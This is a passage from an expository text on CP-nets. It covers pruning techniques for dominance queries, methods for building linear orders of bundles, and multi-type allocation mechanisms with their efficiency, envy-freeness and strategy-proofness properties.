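The tree algorithm can also fail when a variable has three values, even if the network is a chain. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, A affects B and B affects C. The agent prefers a to a'. The ranking of B is b3 ≻ b2 ≻ b1 given a, and b3 ≻ b1 ≻ b2 given a'. The agent prefers c' to c when B is b2, and c to c' otherwise.

Suppose the search starts at a'b1c and the target is ab3c'. The algorithm first changes B, the lowest variable that can improve, from b1 to b3. But C can only change to c' when B is b2, and B can't return from b3 to b2, so the search has to pass through b2 on the way to b3. The successful series changes a' to a, then b1 to b2, c to c', and b2 to b3.

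Yaman and desJardins identify a class of networks that avoids this problem. Each variable's values have a natural order, such as prices from low to high, and every row ranks them in that order or its reverse. A single cut-off divides the values into two groups, and the rankings of the variable's children depend only on which group its value is in. In one example, an online seller accepts prices from 1 to 1,000 dollars and prefers a cheque for prices up to 50 dollars and a card above that. The search then needs to consider only two of the 1,000 prices, one on each side of the cut-off. Testing dominance in these "more-or-less" networks is no harder than in yes/no networks of the same shape.

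### Shortening the search

For other networks, the usual approach is to search through the improving flips and discard branches that can't reach the target. One rule, suffix fixing, applies when the last variables in the topological sort already have their target values. The search then doesn't need to flip them, since no earlier variable depends on them. Suppose the diner starts from fish, fish soup and red wine, and the target is meat, vegetable soup and red wine. The wine already matches the target, so the search skips the flip to white wine and tries changing only the soup and the main course.

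Another rule, least-variable flipping, extends the tree algorithm's bottom-up order to other networks. It is safe when every variable is yes/no and there is at most one directed path between any two variables, but it can miss valid series of flips in other networks. Boutilier and colleagues still recommend using it to choose which flips to try first.

Forward pruning checks the variables one at a time, parents first. It tests whether each variable could get from its starting value to its target value using any rows that might apply, and removes values that can't appear on the way. If a variable without parents would have to get worse, the answer is no without a search. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* instead uses a recursive algorithm that splits a query into queries on smaller networks.

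Numerical scores can also rule out dominance. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk give each variable of a yes/no network a weight one greater than the total weight of its children. For the dinner, the weights are 1 for the wine, 2 for the soup and 3 for the main course. A bundle's penalty is the total weight of its faults. An improving flip removes one fault and adds at most one for each child, so it reduces the penalty by at least one. If o dominates o', the penalty of o is therefore lower by at least the number of variables in which they differ. Each of the two set menus has a penalty of 3, so neither dominates the other.

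Laing, Thwaites and Gosling (2017), in *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, developed a similar score that accounts for the number of values and the paths through the dependency graph. They compared it with penalties and suffix fixing on 100 random acyclic networks of each size from three to ten yes/no variables, with ten random queries per network.

Of the 8,000 queries, 5,870 had the answer no. The new score's initial check identified 96 per cent of these without any search, compared with 86 per cent for penalties. For networks whose variables had up to five values, the figures were 88 and 74 per cent. Passing the check doesn't prove dominance, but only about one in ten of the queries that passed had the answer no. In the networks with more values, more than one in four did.

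The new score was also the fastest of the three methods when used alone. For yes/no networks, combining it with suffix fixing was even faster, but adding penalties took more time than it saved. For variables with more values, combining all three was fastest on average. These results may depend on how the researchers generated the networks. Allen and colleagues warn that the ad hoc methods common in earlier experiments may have introduced a large statistical bias.

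The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the order a typical network fixes. Of the 8,000 queries on yes/no variables, 2,130 were true and about 263 compared a bundle with itself. Since each pair was equally likely to come up in either order, these networks must have ranked about 55 per cent of the pairs of different bundles. The same calculation gives about half for variables with up to five values.

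## Producing one linear order

Many allocation procedures need a complete ranking of the bundles, but an acyclic CP-net usually leaves some pairs open. The designer must then choose one of the linear orders that satisfy the network. Laing and colleagues point out that the network gives no reason to think any of these orders is more likely than another to be the agent's own. Several methods produce an order that agrees with every row of every table, but they differ in how much computation they need and how they order the open pairs. For the three-variable dinner, the only open pair is the two set menus: meat with vegetable soup and white wine (ab'c), and fish with vegetable soup and red wine (a'b'c').

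### Sorting the whole preference graph

The most direct method is a topological sort of the induced preference graph. The designer adds a bundle to the list once every bundle reachable from it by a single improving flip is already there. For the dinner, abc comes first because no flip improves it. The next two are abc' and ab'c', each of which has just one improving flip, to the bundle before it. Both set menus are then available, and the designer can add them in either order. The remaining bundles follow in the order a'b'c, a'bc, a'bc'.

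A computer program typically makes such a choice based on an arbitrary detail of its code, such as the order in which it stores the bundles. Renaming the values could then reverse the ranking of the two menus. Choosing at random among the available bundles doesn't make all the orders equally likely. In a separable network with three yes/no variables, the best bundle comes first, followed by two bundles with a single fault each. Two bundles are then available, one of which combines those two faults. A random choice puts that combined bundle in fourth place half the time, although only a quarter of the 48 possible orders have it there.

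With n yes/no variables, the graph has n·2^(n−1) arrows, because each variable divides the 2^n bundles into 2^(n−1) pairs that differ only in that variable. Ten variables give 5,120 arrows, twenty give about 10.5 million, and forty give about 22 trillion, which is too many to sort in practice. For small networks, the full sort's advantages over quicker methods are that it also works for consistent networks with cycles and, with the right choices, can produce any order that satisfies the network.

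### Ranking by one variable at a time

In their proof that every acyclic CP-net is consistent, Boutilier and colleagues construct a linear order directly from the tables. The designer takes a variable X that has no parents and whose values rank x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₖ. For each value xᵢ, the designer forms a smaller network Nᵢ by deleting X and keeping only the rows for xᵢ in the tables of X's children. The designer orders the bundles of each smaller network the same way, until only one variable is left and its single row gives the order. The full list puts the bundles that contain x₁ first, in the order for N₁, then those that contain x₂, in the order for N₂, and so on.

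Induction on the number of variables shows that this order satisfies the network. A network with one variable has one row, which is the order itself. Suppose the procedure works for every acyclic network with fewer than n variables, and apply it to one with n. Deleting a variable can't create a cycle, so each Nᵢ is acyclic and the order within each block satisfies it. If two bundles differ only in X, they lie in different blocks, and the block with the better value comes first. If they differ only in some other variable, they have the same value of X, so they lie in the same block. The network for that block contains the row that ranks them, so they are in the right order.

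In the dinner example, this puts the four meat dinners above the four fish dinners. Among the meat dinners, those with fish soup come first, and dinners with the same soup are ordered by wine, which gives abc, abc', ab'c', ab'c. The fish dinners follow in the order a'b'c', a'b'c, a'bc, a'bc'. The meat menu is therefore fourth and the fish menu fifth.

If the designer takes the variables in the same sequence in every block, the result is a lexicographic extension, and the sequence is the importance order. The designer can then compare two bundles without building the list, by finding the most important variable on which they differ. Its parents come earlier in the sequence, so they have the same values in both bundles, and the row for those values in the variable's table shows which bundle ranks higher.

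A lexicographic extension assumes that a better value of one variable outweighs all the less important variables combined. The diner's tables imply only that each variable outweighs its own child, not that a fault in the main course is worse than faults in the soup and wine together. The meat menu ranks above the fish menu because of that extra assumption.

The assumption excludes most of the possible orders when the variables are independent. A separable network with three yes/no variables has six importance orders, so only six of its 48 linear orders are lexicographic extensions. The dinner network has only one importance order, because the arrows fix the sequence of main course, soup and wine. Its other linear order, with the fish menu in fourth place, is not a lexicographic extension.

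The construction also allows a different sequence in each block. Suppose the main course affects both the soup and the wine, but neither of these affects the other. The designer could compare the soup first in meat dinners and the wine first in fish dinners. Two of the four linear orders that satisfy this network use a different sequence in each block.

*A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) studies lexicographic preference trees, which describe orders of this kind. Each node contains one or more variables and a table that ranks their values, and different values can lead to different branches. To compare two bundles, the designer follows their shared branch to the first node where the bundles differ and uses that node's table to rank them. The tree gives a linear order exactly when every variable appears on every branch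 and every rule in the tables gives a linear order of the values.

In one example, a traveller chooses when to leave, which city to visit, and whether to fly or drive. If the traveller leaves next month, driving to any city is better than flying to any city, so the means of transport matters more than the destination. If the traveller leaves now, flying to the second-choice city is better than driving to the favourite one. The rows of a CP-net can't express either statement, because a row only compares bundles that differ in one variable, and the bundles in these statements may differ in two.

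### Reading a bundle as a binary number

Brafman, Pilotto and colleagues (2011), in *The Next Best Solution*, give lexicographic extensions a convenient numerical form. They take the variables in importance order and write 0 for a variable that has its best value given its parents' values, and 1 for a variable that does not. Each 1 therefore marks a fault. If we read the string as a binary number, lower numbers are better:

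| Place | Bundle | String | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | 000 | 0 |
| 2 | abc' | 001 | 1 |
| 3 | ab'c' | 010 | 2 |
| 4 | ab'c | 011 | 3 |
| 5 | a'b'c' | 100 | 4 |
| 6 | a'b'c | 101 | 5 |
| 7 | a'bc | 110 | 6 |
| 8 | a'bc' | 111 | 7 |

The numbers follow the lexicographic order. Two bundles have the same digits up to the first variable on which they differ. The same row applies to both bundles at that variable, so the one with the better value gets a 0 and the other gets a 1. Later digits can't change which number is smaller.

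A bundle's place in the order is its number plus one. Fish with vegetable soup and white wine gives 101, or 5, so it is the sixth-best dinner. To find the bundle in a given place, the designer reads the string from left to right and looks up one row per variable. Each variable's parents come earlier in the string, so the designer already knows which row applies. With ten yes/no variables, the bundle in 700th place has the number 699, or 1010111011 in binary, and the designer can find it with ten lookups, without listing the other 1,023 bundles.

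To find the next bundle, the designer adds one to the number. In binary, this changes the last 0 to 1 and every digit after it to 0. The last variable without a fault therefore takes its worse value, and each later variable takes its best value given its parents. The meat menu has the string 011, so the next string is 100, which is the fish menu. The main course changes to fish, the soup stays vegetable because that is best with fish, and the wine changes to red because that is best with vegetable soup.

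Brafman, Rossi and colleagues (2010), in *Finding the Next Solution in Constraint- and Preference-Based Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, prove that this takes polynomial time. The operation is useful when a customer rejects a shop's first suggestion, when a search engine shows the best few results, and in stable matching.

The strings in both papers use only 0 and 1, but the same idea works for larger types if each digit gives the value's position in its row, counting from 0. Suppose a student chooses among ten topics and ten dates, and the topic matters more. A bundle with the student's fourth-best topic and seventh-best date for that topic has the digits 3 and 6, which form the number 36, so it is 37th of the 100 bundles.

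If some bundles are impossible, the designer can keep moving to the next bundle in the order until a possible one appears. This works well if most bundles are possible, but may take exponentially many steps if few are. Brafman and colleagues prove that finding the next possible bundle is NP-hard in general, even when the CP-net is acyclic. It becomes easy if each constraint links two variables, the links form a tree, and the tree can be rooted so that no variable is directly above one that affects it in the CP-net. A program can then find the last variable that can take a worse value without breaking its constraint with the variable directly above it, make that change, and give the later variables their best permitted values.

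### Sorting a short list

Sometimes the designer needs to order only a few bundles, such as the menus a restaurant offers. Boutilier and colleagues do this with ordering queries. The answer to an ordering query is yes if at least one order that satisfies the network ranks bundle o above bundle o'. This is a weaker condition than o dominating o', and it is much easier to check.

To compare two bundles, o and o', the designer finds each variable that differs between them while all the variables that directly or indirectly affect it have the same values in both. If o has the better value on all the variables found, it goes above o'. If o is better on some and o' on others, either order is possible. One pass through the network finds these variables, so a comparison takes time proportional to n, the number of variables in the network.

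Suppose the restaurant adds a third menu, fish with fish soup and white wine (a'bc). The meat menu goes above both fish menus because of its main course. The two fish menus first differ in the soup, and vegetable soup is better with fish, so a'b'c' goes above a'bc. They also differ in the wine, but that difference doesn't count because the preferred wine depends on the soup. In a chain like this one, only one variable counts in each comparison, so the procedure always gives the lexicographic order. When houses and cars are ranked independently, the procedure lets the designer choose between a better house and a better car.

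To sort m bundles, the designer compares all m(m−1)/2 pairs (190 for twenty menus), draws an arrow for each pair with a fixed order, and topologically sorts the result. This takes O(nm²) time.

The result never contradicts the CP-net. If o dominates o', then by the earlier test for ruling out dominance, o' can't have the better value on any variable that counts in their comparison, so the procedure places o above o'. The arrows also can't form a cycle. Suppose they did, and let X be the first variable in a topological sort of the network that changes anywhere in the cycle. Every variable that affects X stays the same throughout, so X counts every time it changes, and the same row applies each time. Each arrow runs from a better bundle to a worse one, so X could only get worse and never return to its original value.

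The designer has to compare every pair of bundles, because two bundles that can go in either order are not tied. Suppose the list contains the third-best house with the third-best car, then the best house with the worst car, then the second-best house with the second-best car. A program that compares only neighbours and treats undecided pairs as tied will leave the list as it is, even though the last bundle has a better house and a better car than the first.

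If the designer has already chosen an importance order, sorting the bundles by their strings is quicker, taking about nm log m steps. Ordering queries have the advantage of leaving some pairs undecided, so the designer can order those pairs by another criterion, such as price.

### Adding up penalties

The penalties described earlier, which add up the weights of a bundle's faults, can also produce an order: the bundle with the lower penalty ranks higher. The weights decide which of the two set menus is better, because the fish menu's only fault is in the main course, while the meat menu's faults are in the soup and the wine:

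| Weights for main course, soup, wine | Penalty of meat menu | Penalty of fish menu | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | meat menu higher |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 2.5, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | fish menu higher |

All three sets of weights rank the other dinners the same way. The first set gives the lexicographic order, because the weights are the place values of a three-digit binary number. The last set gives the other linear order that satisfies the network.

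The weights can't be arbitrary, because every improving flip must reduce the penalty. With yes/no variables, a flip of X removes one fault and adds at most one in each child, so the penalty is certain to fall if every weight is positive and

w(X) > the sum of w(Y) over the children Y of X.

For the dinner, the main course must therefore weigh more than the soup, and the soup more than the wine. The main course need not weigh more than the soup and wine together, so the weights can order the open pair either way.

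For variables with more than two values, suppose the penalty is the weight times the value's position in its row, counting from 0. An improving flip of X moves it up at least one position. A child Y with d(Y) values can drop by at most d(Y) − 1 positions. The condition becomes

w(X) > the sum of w(Y) × (d(Y) − 1) over the children Y of X.

*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2003) uses such weights to translate an acyclic CP-net into soft constraints. A soft constraint assigns a penalty to each combination of values of a few variables, and a solver looks for the bundle with the lowest total penalty. The translation has one soft constraint for each variable and its parents. It is useful in product configuration, which has to combine a manufacturer's rules about which components fit together with a customer's preferences. Comparing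 the total penalties of two bundles takes linear time, so it is much easier than testing dominance.

Their algorithm works from children to parents. A variable without children gets weight 1, and any other variable gets the sum of w(Y) × d(Y) over its children Y. These weights always meet the condition. For the dinner, the weights are 1 for the wine, 2 for the soup and 4 for the main course, which gives the lexicographic order.

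In other networks, the algorithm can produce ties. The main example has the same structure as the choice of jacket, trousers and shirt, with a fourth variable that depends on the shirt. The weights are 4 for the jacket, 4 for the trousers, 2 for the shirt and 1 for the fourth variable. A bundle with faults in the jacket and the shirt has a total weight of 6, so it ties with a bundle that has faults in the trousers and the shirt. Ties occur only between bundles that the CP-net does not rank, so the designer can break them in any way. But the equal weights imply that the jacket and the trousers are equally important, which the agent never said either.

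Domshlak and colleagues also give a version that compares bundles lexicographically, without ties. They consider the penalties less drastic, because a tie leaves the choice to the user. Their 2006 paper combines the two versions and leaves a pair of bundles open if they rank it in opposite ways. For example, suppose a fault in the jacket has a penalty of 4, while faults in the trousers and the shirt together have a penalty of 6. The bundle with one fault ranks higher by penalty, but the other ranks higher in a lexicographic order with the jacket first, so the pair stays open. The combination still orders some pairs that the CP-net leaves open. For the dinner, for instance, both versions place the meat menu above the fish menu.

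Penalties that rise in equal steps can't express every trade-off. The student ranks the topics t1 ≻ t2 ≻ t3 and the dates d1 ≻ d2 ≻ d3, but reverses the dates for t3. Suppose each step down in the dates adds a penalty of 1. Changing t3 to the preferred topic t2 while keeping d3 moves the date from best to worst, so each step down in the topics must add more than 2. Then t1 with its worst date always beats t2 with its best date, although the tables leave that comparison open.

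*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) avoids this problem by allowing separate numbers for each value in each row. Domshlak and colleagues adapted their weight condition from this work. In terms of penalties, the exact requirement is that improving a variable must lower its own penalty by at least as much as it raises the total penalty of its children, for every combination of the other values. To exclude ties, the reduction must be larger than the increase. For the student, the penalties could be 0 for t1, 0.5 for t2 and 3 for t3, with steps of 1 for the dates. The gap between t1 and t2 can be small because the dates have the same ranking for both topics. The gap of 2.5 between t2 and t3 exceeds the penalty of 2 that can be added when the ranking of the dates reverses. With these numbers, t2 with d1 ranks above t1 with d2, so the date now decides all three open pairs.

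This flexibility requires someone to supply the numbers. *UCP-Networks* also describes an interactive procedure in which the agent answers questions about the weights only until a nearly optimal choice can be identified.

Laing and colleagues calculate the scores they use for dominance queries from the network alone, so the scores can also order the bundles without asking the user further questions. They use equal steps between the values in a row because the CP-net doesn't show whether the second-best value is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the third. For the dinner, a fault in the main course lowers the score by 1.5, one in the soup by 0.5 and one in the wine by 0.125, so the meat menu again ranks above the fish menu.

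Their algorithm takes O(n⁴) time to compute each score, or O(n⁴m + m²) to order m bundles. They recommend it over ordering queries for long lists. If we ignore constant factors, it takes fewer steps than ordering queries only when m is greater than n⁴/(n−1). With ten yes/no variables, that threshold is 1,111 bundles, which is more than the 1,024 possible. With twenty, it is about 8,400 of roughly a million possible bundles, so the scores are more useful for larger networks.

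Penalties make it easy to compare two bundles, but finding the next bundle can be hard. Suppose a separable network has one variable with weight t − ½, where t is a whole number, and all the other weights are whole numbers. The bundle whose only fault is in the first variable has penalty t − ½. The next bundle has penalty t exactly when some of the other weights add up to t. Finding such weights is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. Brafman and colleagues use this argument to show that finding the next bundle is NP-hard for weighted constraints, however the designer breaks ties. In their 2011 summary, they report that when each constraint involves a single variable and ties are broken lexicographically, the problem is hard only if the weights are large.

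### When to ask about importance

An allocator often doesn't need to ask the agent about importance. If the agent will receive its best available bundle and can combine the remaining items freely, the forward sweep finds that bundle without a complete order. Pairs of bundles that the CP-net leaves unordered matter if only certain combinations are available, or if the procedure uses each bundle's place in the ranking. In those cases, it is worth asking the agent about variables whose relative importance the arrows don't fix, such as a house and a car with independent rankings.

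The designer should ask whether the agent would take the better house with the worst car over the next house down with the best car. Asking "does the house matter more than the car?" is too vague, because an agent may say yes and still prefer the second-best house with the best car to the best house with the worst car. A lexicographic order would then rank those two bundles in the wrong order.

With ten houses and ten cars, there are nine such questions, one for each pair of neighbouring houses in the ranking. If the agent chooses the better house every time, the agent prefers every bundle with each house to every bundle with the next one in the ranking. The nine answers then settle all 2,025 open pairs and confirm the lexicographic order. If the agent sometimes chooses the better car, the designer knows where that order fails and can ask about the pairs that remain open.

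Dependencies between the types can reduce the number of questions. For the student with three topics and three dates, the tables already place every bundle with t2 above every bundle with t3. The next question is whether the student prefers t1 with d3 or t2 with d1. If the student chooses t1 with d3, that settles all three open pairs. Otherwise, the other two pairs need a question each.

For the dinner, the designer has to ask which of the two menus the diner prefers. Asking for an importance order wouldn't help, because the arrows allow only one such order. If the diner chooses the fish menu, the designer can record the answer with weights such as 2.5, 2 and 1, or add an arrow from the meat menu to the fish menu in the preference graph before sorting it. Adding an arrow between the bundles in an open pair never creates a cycle. In a larger network, the designer should update the graph after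 each answer, since one new arrow may settle several other pairs.

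## Allocating goods that nobody owns yet

In the one-item-per-type setting, n agents share p types of goods, with n items of each type, and no money changes hands. Unlike in a housing market, nobody owns anything at the start. A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reported preferences into an allocation. Many mechanisms use only each agent's best remaining bundle, which an acyclic CP-net always determines.

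### Efficiency, envy and honesty

An allocation is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other allocation is better for at least one agent and worse for none. It is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can get a better bundle by misreporting its preferences.

With whole items, some envy is often unavoidable. If two students have the same favourite bundle and one of them gets it, the other will envy that student. A mechanism can treat them more equally by drawing lots, or by dividing the items if they are divisible. Each agent then receives shares of several bundles, and the shares add up to one. A share is a probability if the mechanism draws lots and a fraction if it divides the items.

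The usual way to compare shares is stochastic dominance. For a bundle x, let U(x) be the set that contains x and every bundle the agent prefers to x. The shares p stochastically dominate the shares q if, for every bundle x,

the sum of p(y) over all y in U(x) ≥ the sum of q(y) over all y in U(x).

The prefix "sd" marks the standards that use this comparison. An assignment of shares is sd-efficient if no different assignment dominates it for every agent, and sd-envy-free if each agent's shares dominate everyone else's under that agent's own preferences. A mechanism is sd-strategy-proof if reporting truthfully always gives an agent shares that dominate those from any false report. Weak sd-envy-freeness requires only that another agent's shares never dominate an agent's own unless the two are identical. Weak sd-strategy-proofness requires only that the shares from a false report never dominate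 those from the truthful report unless the two are identical.

### Picking bundles in turn

In a serial dictatorship, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and each picks its best remaining bundle. Suppose three students share three topics and three dates, with these preferences:

| Student | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | topics: t1 ≻ t2 ≻ t3 | dates: d1 ≻ d2 ≻ d3 given t1; d3 ≻ d2 ≻ d1 given t2 or t3 |
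| 3 | dates: d1 ≻ d2 ≻ d3 | topics: t2 ≻ t1 ≻ t3 given d1; t1 ≻ t3 ≻ t2 given d2; t3 ≻ t2 ≻ t1 given d3 |

If the students choose in the order 1, 2, 3, student 1 picks t1 and then d1, the best date for that topic. Student 2 takes t2, the better of the two remaining topics, and d3, the best date for it. Student 3 gets the remaining t3 and d2. If the order is 3, 2, 1, student 3 starts with the date d1 and adds t2. Student 2 then takes t1 with d2, and student 1 gets t3 with d3.

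Each student takes exactly one topic and one date, and the next student can combine any topic and date that remain. The available bundles therefore always form a full product, so the forward sweep works at every turn without a linear extension. The tables of students 1 and 2 leave three pairs of bundles unordered, and those of student 3 leave two, but no pick depends on these pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that the best remaining bundle is unique for any number of types, even if the types have different numbers of items left.

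Serial dictatorships are strategy-proof because a student's report has no effect on which items remain when their turn comes, so a false report cannot get them a better bundle. Serial dictatorships are also efficient. Suppose a different allocation were better for some students and worse for none. Of the students whose bundles differ, the first to pick could have chosen the new bundle but preferred the old one, so the change would make that student worse off. The allocation is therefore efficient whichever linear orders satisfying the CP-nets are the students' true preferences.

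However, the students who pick late may envy the others. With the order 3, 2, 1, student 1 gets (t3, d3) and envies student 2, who has (t1, d2). We can't tell from the tables whether student 1 also envies student 3, because (t3, d3) and (t2, d1) are an open pair.

Mackin and Xia prove that, with at least two agents and two types, and when agents may report any linear order of the bundles, serial dictatorships are the only mechanisms that are strategy-proof, non-bossy and category-wise neutral. Non-bossiness means that no agent can change someone else's bundle by reporting differently without also changing its own. Category-wise neutrality means that renaming the items of a type only renames them in the result.

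The theorem needs all three conditions. Without strategy-proofness, a mechanism could give each bundle points for its place in an agent's ranking and choose the allocation with the highest total. Without non-bossiness, agent 1 could pick first and the order in which the others pick could depend on agent 1's second choice. Without neutrality, that order could depend on which bundle agent 1 takes. Mackin and Xia call their theorem "somewhat negative" and consider non-bossiness the least natural of the three.

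### Picking one item at a time

Mackin and Xia also propose a larger family, called categorial sequential allocation mechanisms. The designer orders all pairs of an agent and a type, and at each pair the agent chooses one remaining item of that type. In a serial dictatorship, each agent makes all their choices in a row. In a balanced mechanism for two types, the agents choose topics in one order and dates in the reverse order. With ten students, either mechanism requires 20 choices of a single item, whereas reporting preferences directly would require each student to rank all 100 bundles.

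An agent that chooses a date before a topic doesn't know which topic it will get. Mackin and Xia consider two simple ways to choose. An optimistic agent finds its best available bundle and takes the item from that bundle. A pessimistic agent finds the worst available bundle containing each item, one item at a time, and takes the item whose worst bundle is best.

An acyclic CP-net determines what both an optimistic and a pessimistic agent choose. The optimistic agent uses a forward sweep with its earlier items fixed. The pessimistic agent assumes the worst available values for the variables that affect the current type, and uses the row for those values. Suppose that row ranks item a above item b, and let w be the rest of the worst bundle that contains a. Then b with w is at least as good as the worst bundle that contains b, and changing b to a is an improving flip, so the worst bundle with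 a is better than the worst bundle with b. If student 1 has to choose a date first, an optimistic student picks d1, the best date for t1, and a pessimistic student picks d3, the best date for t3.

Measuring the results by rank requires a linear order. The tables place student 1's bundle (t3, d3) between fifth and seventh out of nine. The three students' ranks add up to 10 with the picking order 1, 2, 3, and to between 8 and 10 with the picking order 3, 2, 1. Whether the second picking order is better by this measure depends on how student 1 ranks the pairs of bundles that the tables leave unordered.

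For agents with linear orders, Mackin and Xia calculate how bad the ranks can get. Let kᵢ be the number of items of type i that remain when an agent chooses from that type. A pessimistic agent's bundle ranks no lower than

nᵖ − the sum of (kᵢ − 1) over all types.

An optimistic agent's bundle ranks no lower than nᵖ + 1 minus a product of the numbers kᵢ. The product includes only the types that the agent chooses after the last point at which someone else could take an item it was counting on. In a serial dictatorship, nobody can interrupt, so it includes every type. For ten students with ten topics and ten dates, these formulas give:

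| Mechanism | Highest possible total of the ranks | Lowest rank any student could get |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, optimistic students | 625 | 100th |
| Balanced mechanism, pessimistic students | 910 | 91st |

With optimistic agents, a serial dictatorship has the best worst-case total rank of any mechanism in the family, but the last agent may get its least preferred bundle. The balanced mechanism gives the worst-off agent a slightly better guarantee. Mackin and Xia also show that all agents can get their worst-case ranks at once, even when another allocation would give all but one agent their first choice and the remaining agent its first or second choice. With ten agents, the total rank of that other allocation would be at most 11.

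Strategic agents, who know each other's preferences and plan ahead, have a better guarantee: their worst possible rank is nᵖ + 1 minus the product of kᵢ over all types. In the balanced mechanism, the student who picks first among topics and last among dates could get their 100th choice if optimistic, but at worst their 91st if strategic.

Mackin and Xia also ran simulations with two types and two to eleven agents, using 2,000 random sets of preferences per setting. Serial dictatorships with optimistic agents had the lowest average total rank, and balanced mechanisms with pessimistic agents were best on average for the worst-off agent. They drew the preferences from the Mallows model, which generates random rankings of whole bundles around a common reference ranking. Few such rankings satisfy an acyclic CP-net, so the results may not carry over to agents whose preferences satisfy one.

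### Random priority

Wang and colleagues propose three mechanisms for agents who report partial orders. Each mechanism first uses a topological sort to turn every partial order into a linear one, but acyclic CP-nets don't need this step because the best remaining bundle is already unique. For partial orders in general, the choice of sort can matter a great deal, and in one example it determines whether a family gets all the rice or only half of it.

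Multi-type random priority (MRP) is a serial dictatorship with a random order. The six possible orders give the three students these bundles:

| Order | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | (t1, d1) | (t2, d3) | (t3, d2) |
| 2, 1, 3 or 2, 3, 1 | (t2, d3) | (t1, d1) | (t3, d2) |
| 3, 1, 2 | (t1, d2) | (t3, d3) | (t2, d1) |
| 3, 2, 1 | (t3, d3) | (t1, d2) | (t2, d1) |

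Students 1 and 2 have the same chances, but student 3 may envy them. Student 3 has a 1/3 chance of getting (t1, d2) or a bundle they prefer to it, and would have a 1/2 chance with student 1's lottery. MRP is therefore not sd-envy-free, although it is weakly sd-envy-free. Student 3 has a better chance than student 1 of getting their favourite bundle, (t2, d1).

Random priority can also leave mutually beneficial trades unmade, even with a single type of good. Suppose two students rank four topics a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, and two others rank them b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c. Each of the first two has a 5/12 chance of getting a, 5/12 of c, 1/12 of b and 1/12 of d. Each of the other two has a 5/12 chance of getting b, 5/12 of d, 1/12 of a and 1/12 of c. All four would gain if the first two traded their chances of b and d for the others' chances of a and c.

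### Eating bundles at equal speed

Multi-type probabilistic serial (MPS) is designed for divisible goods. Each agent "eats" its best available bundle at a rate of one unit of each type per unit of time. When an item runs out, every bundle that contains it becomes unavailable, and the agents eating those bundles switch to their next-best available bundle. After one unit of time, all the items have run out.

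If topics and dates were divisible, the three students would eat as follows:

| Time | Students 1 and 2 | Student 3 | Runs out at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | (t1, d1) | (t2, d1) | d1 |
| 1/3 to 4/9 | (t1, d2) | (t1, d2) | t1 |
| 4/9 to 7/9 | (t2, d3) | (t3, d2) | t2 |
| 7/9 to 17/18 | (t3, d3) | (t3, d2) | d3 |
| 17/18 to 1 | (t3, d2) | (t3, d2) | t3 and d2 |

Student 3's shares of (t1, d2) and the bundles they prefer to it now add up to 4/9. Student 1's shares of the same bundles have the same total, so student 3 no longer has a reason to envy student 1 over these bundles.

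MPS is sd-efficient for every kind of partial order. If it were not, some set of trades could improve the assignment for everyone involved. Among the items that the traders would gain, one ran out first. Some trader must give up a bundle containing this item for a bundle they prefer. That trader ate the less preferred bundle only because some item in the better one had already run out. So an item that a trader would gain ran out even earlier, which is a contradiction.

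The third mechanism, multi-type general dictatorship (MGD), combines the other two. Agents take turns in a fixed order, and each selects its best remaining bundle and shares it equally with every agent with the same completed order. Students 1 and 2 each get half of (t1, d1) and half of (t2, d3), and student 3 gets all of (t3, d2). This is equivalent to flipping a coin to choose between the turn orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3. MGD is sd-efficient and works for whole items, but it treats agents equally only if their preferences are identical.

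An agent may also gain by copying another agent's ranking. Suppose three agents share items a, b and c. Agent 1 ranks them a ≻ b ≻ c, agent 2 a ≻ c ≻ b, and agent 3 c ≻ a ≻ b. Agent 3 gets b, its last choice, because the other two have taken a and c. If agent 3 submitted agent 1's ranking, it would get half of a and half of b instead.

### What acyclic CP-nets restore

Wang and colleagues prove that no mechanism can be both sd-efficient and sd-envy-free for all partial orders. In their proof, three agents share three items. Agent 1 ranks them a ≻ b ≻ c, agent 2 ranks them c ≻ b ≻ a, and agent 3 has no ranking. For agent 3, the set U(x) contains only x, so sd-envy-freeness requires agent 3's share of every item to be at least as large as anyone else's. Since each agent's shares add up to one, everyone must get a third of each item. But agents 1 and 2 would both gain if agent 1 traded its third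 of c for agent 2's third of a.

An acyclic CP-net rules out this case because every row ranks all the items of its type. With acyclic CP-nets, MPS is sd-efficient and sd-envy-free. While any bundle in U(x) is available, an agent's best available bundle is at least as good as that bundle, so the agent eats from U(x). The agent's total share of U(x) therefore equals the time at which the last bundle in the set becomes unavailable. Nobody else can have a larger share, because everyone eats at the same speed. With other partial orders, an agent might spend this time eating a bundle that it hasn't ranked against x.

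The unique best bundle also makes MRP sd-strategy-proof. For each random order, a truthful agent gets the bundle it prefers to all others available, so a false report can't help. An agent that doesn't rank two items lacks this guarantee. If another agent wants item a, and the topological sort happens to put a first for the undecided agent too, each agent gets each item half the time. The undecided agent could get b for certain by claiming to prefer it.

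The table summarises the results of Wang and colleagues. "Always" means for all partial orders.

| Property | MRP | MPS | MGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| sd-efficiency | no | always | always |
| Works as a lottery over whole items | always | no | always |
| Equal treatment of agents with the same preferences | always | always | always |
| sd-envy-freeness | no | with acyclic CP-nets | no |
| Weak sd-envy-freeness | always | always | no |
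| sd-strategy-proofness | with acyclic CP-nets | no | no |
| Weak sd-strategy-proofness | always | with separable CP-nets | no |

MPS can still be manipulated when preferences over one type of good depend on another type. In a counterexample with three agents who all have the same dependency graph, one agent misreports only its preference tables and exchanges 2/9 of a bundle for 2/9 of one it prefers, without losing anything else. If every agent has a separable CP-net, no agent can gain this way.

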